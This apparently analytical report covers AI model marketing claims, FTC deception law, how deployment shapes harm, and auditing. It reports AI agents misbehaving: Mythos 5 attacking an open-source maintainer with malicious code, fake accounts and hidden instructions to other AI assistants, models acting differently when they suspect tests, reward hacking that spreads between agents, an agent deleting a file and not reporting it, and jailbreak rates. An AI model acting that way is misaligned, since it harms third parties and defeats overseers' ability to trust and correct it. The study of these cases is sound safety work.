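Even a claim with all its conditions stated is useful to buyers only if they get the version the company tested. Anthropic assessed the alignment of Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar. The inference is reasonable for the weights the two models share, but Fable 5 customers also get its extra filters.

The comparison table in OpenAI's launch post lists Fable 5.1 at 30.4% on a hacking benchmark, but OpenAI explains in a footnote that the score came from Mythos. Someone who bought Fable for this kind of work would probably find that it refused many of the tasks. OpenAI also says in another footnote that the Sol model in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differs slightly from the one it tested.

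Errors can also cause two documents to report different results for the same model. Astra scored 63.4 on a test of medical questions in the launch post, but 64.7 in the system card, after OpenAI corrected a misconfigured evaluation. The difference is small and the correction favoured OpenAI, but a reader who compared the two documents might think they described different versions of the model.

Benchmark names can hide similar differences. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH", which refers to one part of a smaller version of that benchmark. They also found that when a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the developer's report never included the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outside group's included them 16.6% of the time.

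These mismatches can also make a product look less safe than it is, because developers run many safety tests without the filters they use in production. The product may change after release as well.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

The best-known mismatch dates from April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as open weights. The announcement highlighted a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

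However, in the small print, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it tended to give long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model, which came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers themselves, and tightened its rules. Meta said that it experimented with many custom versions, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. The votes were real and Meta had disclosed the experimental version, but the announcement was still misleading because most readers would have assumed that the score belonged to the model they could download.

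In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) then investigated how companies used LMArena before a launch. They analysed about two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers, and identified unreleased models partly by asking the models who had made them. They found 27 private versions that Meta had tested in the months before Llama 4's release. A company could test many versions this way and publish only the best score.

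Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. If each score contains random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the best of 27 scores will on average be about 20 points above the true value. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from LMArena's contests, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. Companies can train on this data. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

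LMArena disputed much of this. It said that any provider could submit as many versions as it liked, that the policy on private testing was public, and that the study had undercounted open models. It also pointed out that the gain from training was measured on an automated benchmark, not by its human voters, and argued that new votes after a release soon correct a lucky score.

The last argument is good if the company releases the version that won. It doesn't help customers who rely on the launch-day score, and it doesn't apply to a case like Llama 4, where the winning version wasn't the one released. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome too. They suggest that some of the problems emerged gradually as the site's overstretched organisers made concessions to large providers, and they don't allege a plot. Their proposed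 remedies include limiting the number of private versions and banning companies from withdrawing scores they dislike.

### What deception law requires

In the United States, the main federal law on misleading advertising is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Under the FTC's policy on deception, the agency has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. An advertisement can break the law even if every sentence is true, because the FTC considers the overall impression.

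A company must also have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends on the kind of claim, the cost of getting the evidence and the harm if the claim is wrong. If an advertisement cites a particular level of proof, such as a test result, the company must have it. Vague praise that nobody would take literally, which lawyers call puffery, doesn't need evidence.

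OpenAI could argue that "the world's most aligned model" is puffery, but that is harder to claim when it publishes measurements of alignment. The 89% figure is clearly an objective claim, and OpenAI has a test that supports it. The difficult question is whether a reasonable business customer would read the figure as a forecast for its own use. If so, OpenAI's system card contains a less flattering and more relevant number. OpenAI could respond that its sales page described the tests as unusually hard and that other pages gave the details. But the FTC generally expects an important qualification to be clear and close to the claim, so details on another page might not be enough.

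When the FTC wins or settles a case, the resulting order usually requires the company to stop making the claim and to have evidence for similar ones in future. The company may also have to notify customers and keep records, often for 20 years. Breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. It is harder for the FTC to get money for a first offence, because in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of obtaining refunds through the courts. State attorneys general can seek penalties under their own laws, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI includes allegations of deceptive safety claims. Competitors can also sue over false advertising, so Anthropic could in principle challenge the 74.7% figure.

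### From robot lawyers to hospital notes

In September 2024, the FTC announced five cases under Operation AI Comply. The case closest to a claim about model performance was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. Three other cases concerned schemes that promised easy income with the help of AI.

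The fifth was against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. The FTC set aside that order in December 2025, under new leadership. The case concerned what customers might do with a tool, so the reversal doesn't weaken the rule that companies need evidence for their own claims. The FTC applied that rule again in April 2025 to Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, Workado had built the detector for academic writing, and independent tests found it only 53% accurate on general text.

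A settlement in Texas concerned an error rate advertised by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold software for summarising patients' records to hospital staff. The company claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals that used the software.

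If a company checks n summaries and finds no severe errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of severe errors is below about 3/n. To support a claim of less than one in 100,000, it would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. It would also have to define "severe", because a narrow enough definition would let it report almost any rate it wanted.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and didn't pay a penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor check them. It also had to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Requiring OpenAI to explain its figures in the same way would fix most of what went wrong with the 89%, and OpenAI would need only a sentence or two to describe the set-up and give the default rates.

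### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC is now looking at two much larger companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026) reported the investigation on September 30 in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, amid scrutiny of AI security incidents the companies hadn't previously disclosed. In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had issued subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation began in the summer and concerns possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

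Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its share sale to investors. The FTC said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

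None of these steps means that a company broke the law, and an investigation can end without a case. The known incidents mostly took place during the companies' own tests, so they aren't deceptive in themselves. To prove deception, the FTC would have to link them to something the company told customers, such as a claim about its safeguards that its staff knew was false. Internal documents would be the best evidence of what staff knew at the time. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but then it must show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by the benefits.

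### Would liability make companies publish less?

A company may publish fewer safety figures if lawyers can use any figure it publishes against it, as economic models of costly disclosure predict. Transformer's criticism of Astra relied heavily on OpenAI's own system card. If OpenAI had published only the slogan, its critics and a regulator would have had much less evidence.

But deception law applies when a claim goes beyond the evidence, and a company can fix that by making a more modest claim. OpenAI could drop "the world's most aligned" without removing any tests from its system card. Companies also can't easily stop publishing system cards, because California already requires much of the basic information in them and New York will from January.

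The risk is greater for voluntary figures. Pieces has to explain its error rates only if it advertises them, so it could comply by no longer mentioning them. A company considering whether to publish the share of its users who come to harm could also decide to stay silent. Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, found that only one of six risks Anthropic had described to investors was described as specifically on pages for users, so legal pressure can make a company candid with one audience without making it candid with another.

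The subpoenas haven't stopped companies from publishing so far. On November 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 with a section on safety and alignment, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 the same month. This is only weak evidence that companies will stay open, because only a few weeks have passed and a company can keep the section while cutting the awkward details. Counting the caveats and outside testers' findings in each card over the next year would be a better test.

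Regulators could reduce the risk by being lenient when a company publishes its full test results and method in good faith, even if the results later turn out to be wrong. They could be much stricter about advertised figures that leave out the test conditions. Companies would then have less reason to fear publishing a detailed card and more reason to make their sales pages match it.

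## Which layer determines real-world harm

Even perfectly accurate advertising could only show buyers how a model performed in tests. Harm also depends on who uses the model and on the system around it. Since 2024, researchers have argued about how much, if at all, AI safety depends on the model itself.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that people can rarely judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how it will be used. One of their examples is phishing, where a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. A criminal can have a model write that text without showing it the malicious page, so the request can look the same as one from an honest office worker. The model could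 reliably avoid helping criminals only by refusing to write emails.

They make the same argument about biological weapons. Information on creating pathogens is already on the internet, and the harder steps are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions involved are ordinary biology questions, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to ensure it never helped a terrorist. With disinformation, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

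Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some use in training models to refuse, and they accept some exceptions, such as sexual images of children. These are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to make them without knowing the context.

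O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or in how a company deploys the model, and that blanket statements ruling out either approach don't help.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly asking whether anyone can establish safety by studying a model alone, while O'Keefe is asking where to intervene. Training a model to refuse could prevent many attacks without guaranteeing that the model is safe. The main question is how often the model has enough information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, and the answer depends on the type of harm.

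### How the answer changes with the type of harm

Fraud fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument best, because the text of a scam often looks like ordinary business. The company that runs the model has more information than the model does, because it can examine hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes match them to a scam that has already appeared elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this kind of detection was far easier than building safety into the model. But they wrote that nobody had reliable evidence of how well it worked, because developers disclosed so little. Outsiders still can't calculate how much fraud the companies miss.

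**Dependence on chatbots** fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. They excluded overreliance on flawed legal and medical advice from it, and accepted that studying models makes sense for that problem. Emotional dependence is similar in that no attacker is hiding the context. The user may have told the chatbot a great deal, and training affects whether it responds with flattery or an honest opinion.

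Researchers can test for some of this. The AI security startup Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative design tricks). Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns. But a test of separate conversations would miss most of the problem, because dependence develops over weeks and the company decides whether the product remembers past conversations, sends reminders to come back or allows children.

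The model and its filters matter more for weapons knowledge, because one good answer might be enough to help an attacker and a later ban may come too late. Gray Swan found that a single attempt got past safeguards against biological misuse 2.9% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Even at these low rates, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon. They aren't independent, because some people are much better at this than others. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model's safeguards. Enforcement still matters at these rates, because a company that closes an account after five suspicious attempts gets much more protection from the same model than one that allows 500.

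Companies can vet customers and give them different access, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Vetting supplies some of the context that the model lacks, which also weakens the objection that every biology question looks innocent. It doesn't solve the problem of requests that look harmless one at a time, which Trajectory Labs' testers exploited.

Releasing a model's weights removes the developer's filters, monitoring and bans all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that open and closed releases might not differ much in safety if most defences are outside the model. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other tools. In 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically and substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent.

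The first of those judgements needs updating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently tested models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers did not intentionally leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in. As AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes, the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect public deployment. They would be a much better guide to an open-weight model with the same abilities, because its users could run it without the developer's filters. For such a model, the decision to release matters more than anything else the developer does, and the developer can't reverse it.

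Misbehaving agents are the hardest case for the view that safety isn't a property of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score. When an agent attacks a system without being asked to, no criminal has hidden a harmful purpose from it, and it may do the wrong thing despite having all the information it needs.

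### A worked example

An invented example shows how the layers combine. A chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. The model refuses 95% of the malicious requests, and a separate filter stops 80% of the rest. The number of harmful answers that reach users each day is

10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10.

The table shows what happens when one thing changes.

| Change | Malicious requests | Answered by the model | Missed by the filter too |
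|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| The model fails half as often | 1,000 | 25 | 5 |
| The company distributes the model four times as widely | 4,000 | 200 | 40 |
| The company switches off the filter | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

When harm is the product of several factors, halving the model's failures reduces it as much as halving the filter's failures or the number of malicious requests. No factor matters most in general, just as neither length nor width matters more to a field's area. It is more useful to ask which factor varies most between companies or is most likely to fail.

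If the company halves the model's failure rate and distributes the model four times as widely, the number of harmful answers rises from 10 to 20. Its system card would correctly report a safer model, even though the public would face twice as much harm. Each user would be less likely to get a harmful answer, so whether this is an improvement depends on whether harm is counted per request or in total.

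A harmful answer doesn't necessarily cause harm, either. If the answers are phishing emails and spam filters catch 90% of them, only one of the original 10 reaches an inbox. Someone other than the developer runs those filters, and they work whatever the developer does.

The calculation also assumes that the filter is as likely to stop a malicious request that the model answers as any other. This may be badly wrong. Suppose that, when each is tested separately on all 1,000 malicious requests, the filter misses 200 and the model answers 50. If the failures are unrelated, about 10 requests get past both. But the same test results are consistent with anything from 0 harmful answers a day, if the filter catches every request that the model answers, to 50, if it misses them all.

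Safety engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes common mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. It also describes common cause failures, in which one event, such as a flood, disables several systems. The paper suggests using these ideas to assess AI guardrails.

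A filter built from the same model it protects could easily share the model's blind spots. In a similar case, an Anthropic monitor that read a model's reasoning would have missed an attack because the model's reasoning wrongly described the target as simulated. Separate pass rates for the model and the filter can't show this overlap, so a company would need to test the two together and report how many attacks get past both.

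### Grok's instructions and its image button

The best real-world examples of a product changing while its model stays the same come from Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, which told it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

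In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update that had been active for about 16 hours, and said the update was independent of the underlying language model. The update had brought back old instructions, including one to tell it like it is and not worry about offending people who are politically correct. xAI deleted the troublesome lines, which it said it had found by removing instructions and testing the results.

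If xAI's account is accurate, the model's behavior went from acceptable to appalling from one day to the next with no change to its weights, so the instructions must explain the difference. Testing the model before release would have predicted this only if someone had thought to try those instructions. The model may also have mattered, since another company's model might have ignored the same instructions or followed them more sensibly, but nobody ran that comparison. The account also comes from the company responsible, which had an interest in describing the fault as a brief mistake in some old code.

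The image case involved many more people. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures on the site with Grok, including pictures other people had posted. Users asked it to undress women and put them in bikinis. *The New York Times* found that Grok posted about 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

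X restricted the feature to paying subscribers around January 9, 2026, and announced on January 14 that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters later reported that fewer such images were appearing publicly. But its reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often warning that the subject hadn't consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 later that month. Rival chatbots refused the same or very similar requests.

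The figures from before and after the limits measure different things, so they can't be combined to calculate how much harm the limits prevented. The January 8 totals count images on a public site, while the Reuters figures are the share of private test requests that succeeded. Together, the figures suggest that the limits greatly reduced how many people could make such images in public but did much less to stop someone who asked for them in private.

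The new button and the attention it got when Elon Musk, who owns X, posted an edited picture of himself in a bikini explain a 14-fold rise in nine days much better than anything in the weights. But the rise also required a model that would make the images. In a footnote on this type of image, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can't tell whether the person in a picture has consented. They consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes a reasonable trade-off, and one that developers can enforce in the model, at least if it is closed.

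X also had some of the context that the model lacked, because it knew which account had posted a photograph and which was asking to edit it. Limiting users to editing their own pictures would have been crude, since people can save and repost a photograph, but it would have made casual abuse harder without changing the model.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, changed the model itself, although it is sometimes described as the same kind of case. The version released on April 25 was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

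OpenAI explained the cause in some detail the following week. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the system prompt on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

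Training produced the fault, and OpenAI's managers decided to release the model that had it. Someone could have found the sycophancy by studying only the weights, or found by studying only the release process that the company was treating warnings from its own testers as less important than survey-like data from users. A system card with accurate results would not have revealed either problem, because the relevant test didn't exist. OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of how many people the update harmed, so the case is better evidence of how a bad version gets released than of how much damage one does.

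### What happens when different models get the same task

Researchers can't tell from the Grok cases how much models differ, because each case involves only one company's product. To find out, they have to give several models the same task.

Gray Swan's test of reward hacking gives agents ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

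GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. It also reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

The gap between the best and worst models is almost 80-fold, while a system prompt made an elevenfold difference to Claude's failures on harmful requests in Anthropic's experiment. The two tests measure different things, so this doesn't prove that the choice of model matters more than the product around it. But a company that builds agents would be foolish to treat the choice of model as a minor detail.

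Cheating rates also vary between models from the same company. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, while its Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6%. A buyer who relied on a developer's reputation could be badly misled. The choice matters less between the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose rates differ about fivefold.

Because every model faces the same scenarios and Gray Swan keeps the test items private, the differences in their cheating rates are good evidence about the models. They don't measure how often agents cheat in real offices, which depends on how many people use each agent, what work they give it, how closely they check the results and what permissions it has. For example, an agent can't delete another team's file unless its owner has given it permission. A model that cheats in 4.1% of runs could do far more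 damage than one that cheats in half of them if a thousand times as many people use it.

### Replays of the UK incident

In July 2026, AISI tested whether Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

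In the worst run, the AI tried a supply-chain attack, an attempt to corrupt software that the eventual victims rely on. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project, created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then replayed that run without internet access, using another model to simulate the replies Mythos would have received. Mythos had claimed that the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise. The researchers wanted to know whether it would stop if it had better information.

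When an agent's record of its work gets too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers went back to the moment before Mythos submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos's summary, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let Mythos continue or asked it directly about the situation.

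With about four clarifications, Mythos usually answered correctly that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 replays that contained all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

This is strong evidence that missing context alone doesn't explain the incident. Mythos could draw the right conclusion when someone asked, but often didn't act on it during the task. It also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers on that question, it cited a project file containing instructions for Claude, although plenty of human programmers use Claude. Sometimes it even treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish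 its task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

The replays also contain some evidence that deployment matters. A blunt instruction, which anyone who deploys an agent can write, reduced the attacks from 25 in 25 to 3 in 25. In AISI's earlier tests of GPT-6 Astra, more explicit instructions almost eliminated similar behaviour. But neither result is good enough for someone who needs the rate to be zero.

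To see whether the July run was a fluke, the researchers wrote 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them, again without cyber safeguards. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not going through with an attack when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main stated reason for not doing so |
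|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. It might attack if attacking were easier or if it were more capable. METR's judgement that Anthropic's models currently pose low risk also relies mainly on what the models can't yet do. Opus 4.8's rate is probably an underestimate, because the model ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

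Anthropic's newer models look far better than Mythos 5, and part of that improvement may be real. But they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, which Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. Astra, by contrast, may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still count such attacks as a warning, because Mythos made the same claim about a real person.

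These experiments hold the surroundings fixed, so they can show that models differ and that information alone doesn't always stop an attack. They can't show how often this would happen outside hacking exercises or with the normal safeguards on, or that the model was the only cause of the July incident. AISI was in effect the deployer, and it had decided to leave the connection open. Without that connection, even the worst model in the table couldn't have attacked anyone. AISI says that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave, and it has since tightened its own.

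### What happens when agents work in teams

A company can also change an agent's behaviour by putting it in a team with other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine that all ran on the same model. The team had a project manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, which could communicate only through the manager's assignments and shared files.

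In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but missing a case was fatal. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

No agent could meet both the safety and cost targets, so the agents had to choose between them. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that would cost 27 × $4,000 plus 73 × $500, an average of $1,445 per patient.

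With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. In a test set with 28 cases, that means missing 16 or 17 more patients. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. So testing a single agent doesn't show how a team will behave, and neither does testing the same team on a different task.

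Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that somebody else will act. An agent writing one part of the program might never run the whole thing, so it wouldn't notice that patients were dying. If it did notice, it might ignore the problem or treat it as someone else's job. No single agent is obviously behaving badly, because people usually want agents to stay within their assignment.

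Having agents review each other's code didn't close the gap on the sepsis task, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped two of the models, but only partly. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any agent's code. A deployer can do this with a few sentences of instructions, without changing the model's weights.

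The comparison isolates the effect of organisation well, because the model and the task stay the same. It is less informative about actual harm, because the patient records were synthetic, all five models came from Anthropic, and the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap. The team's programs were also cheaper to run, so part of the result might reflect a different trade-off between money and lives.

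Failures can also spread among agents working in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When that record was empty and the agents knew that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

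This is the correlation problem from the worked example. If each agent cheated independently in 2% of cases, a team of nine would contain at least one cheat about 17% of the time, and a checker would usually face a single bad piece of work. When agents copy each other, one agent's cheat can spread to all nine, and an agent meant to check the others may have learned the trick from them. A developer's figure for one agent working alone can't measure this effect. The deployer decides whether agents see each other's rejected work, and Vaid's results suggest that the deployer should remove cheats from the shared record as well as reject them.

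## How audits could examine deployment

A deployer can remove cheats from its agents' shared records, but outsiders usually have to trust that it does. An auditor can replace some of that trust with evidence by comparing the company's claims with a stated standard and with records the public can't see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessments up to December 2025 concentrated on technical systems, and often only on models. Assessors rarely examined safeguards, platform controls or how companies make decisions.

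### What an auditor would check

The table sets out one test for each of five practices. The claims are typical examples rather than quotations.

| Practice | Claim | Standard | Records needed | Test | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Only vetted customers can use our restricted model | The company's vetting criteria and its rules on exceptions | Access logs, vetting files, contracts and side agreements | Pick random accounts from the logs and find the vetting file for each | Leave out customers who buy through a reseller |
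| Monitoring | Our classifiers check all traffic | The monitoring policy and retention terms | Classifier logs, outage reports, billing totals | Compare requests billed with requests checked, and plant some violations | Define "all traffic" to exclude exempt customers |
| Enforcement | We ban rule-breakers and restore accounts we banned by mistake | The usage policy and the reviewers' guidelines | Case files, including dismissed flags | Have independent reviewers decide a random sample again | Rewrite the guidelines to fit past decisions |
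| Marketing | Our model makes 89% fewer mistakes | A reasonable basis for the claim, as advertising law requires | Every test run and every version tested | Repeat the test on the product that customers get | Run many tests and keep the best |
| Product changes | The product still behaves as the system card describes | The company's own definition of a substantial change | Dated logs of prompts, filters and routing | Repeat fixed tests from ordinary accounts on unannounced dates | Recognise the auditor and serve a safer version |

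To examine distribution, the auditor should start from access logs rather than a customer list, because a company that wanted to hide a customer would leave it off the list. The auditor should also read the largest customers' contracts, since exceptions to the usage policy are most likely there. If a cloud company resells the model, the developer's logs won't be enough. The FTC used compulsory orders to get records from both sides of such partnerships, but an auditor hired only by the developer can't compel the cloud company to hand over its records.

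An audit could first test monitoring by comparing the number of requests a provider billed with the number its classifiers checked. If the provider billed customers for 50 million requests in a day and its classifiers checked 48 million, the auditor would need an explanation for the other two million. The explanation may be innocent, such as a contract that exempts some customers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on security, describes the kind of problem that regular counts might catch. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it hadn't noticed earlier, and changed a past risk rating for the worse as a result.

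Auditors can confirm by counting that a classifier ran, but to test whether it worked, they could open ordinary accounts and follow scripts that break the rules. If the company caught 80 out of 100 attempts, its true detection rate for those scripts would probably be between 71% and 87%. Nobody would have to read real users' conversations, but the test would cover only the tricks the auditors thought of.

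For enforcement, the new reviewers shouldn't know what the company decided, and they should use the guidelines that applied at the time of the decision. The sample should include cases in which staff considered calling the police and chose not to, such as OpenAI's decision on the Tumbler Ridge account.

An auditor checking a marketing claim needs the unpublished results as well as the published one. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and a reader who sees only the best score can't tell how much of it was luck. An auditor who repeated OpenAI's computer-use test with its default safeguards would have found a reduction of 63% rather than 89%.

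Product changes are the hardest to follow because they happen often. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to prompts, filters, routing, tools or monitoring thresholds that make an audit out of date even though the model hasn't changed. They suggest that auditors develop a statistical signature of the model they tested and use it to check that customers get the same one. Auditors should run these checks from accounts the company can't link to them. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and software that detects an auditor's account would be much easier to write.

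### Four levels of assurance

An audit that takes three weeks can't justify as much confidence as one that takes three years. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. They emphasise that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
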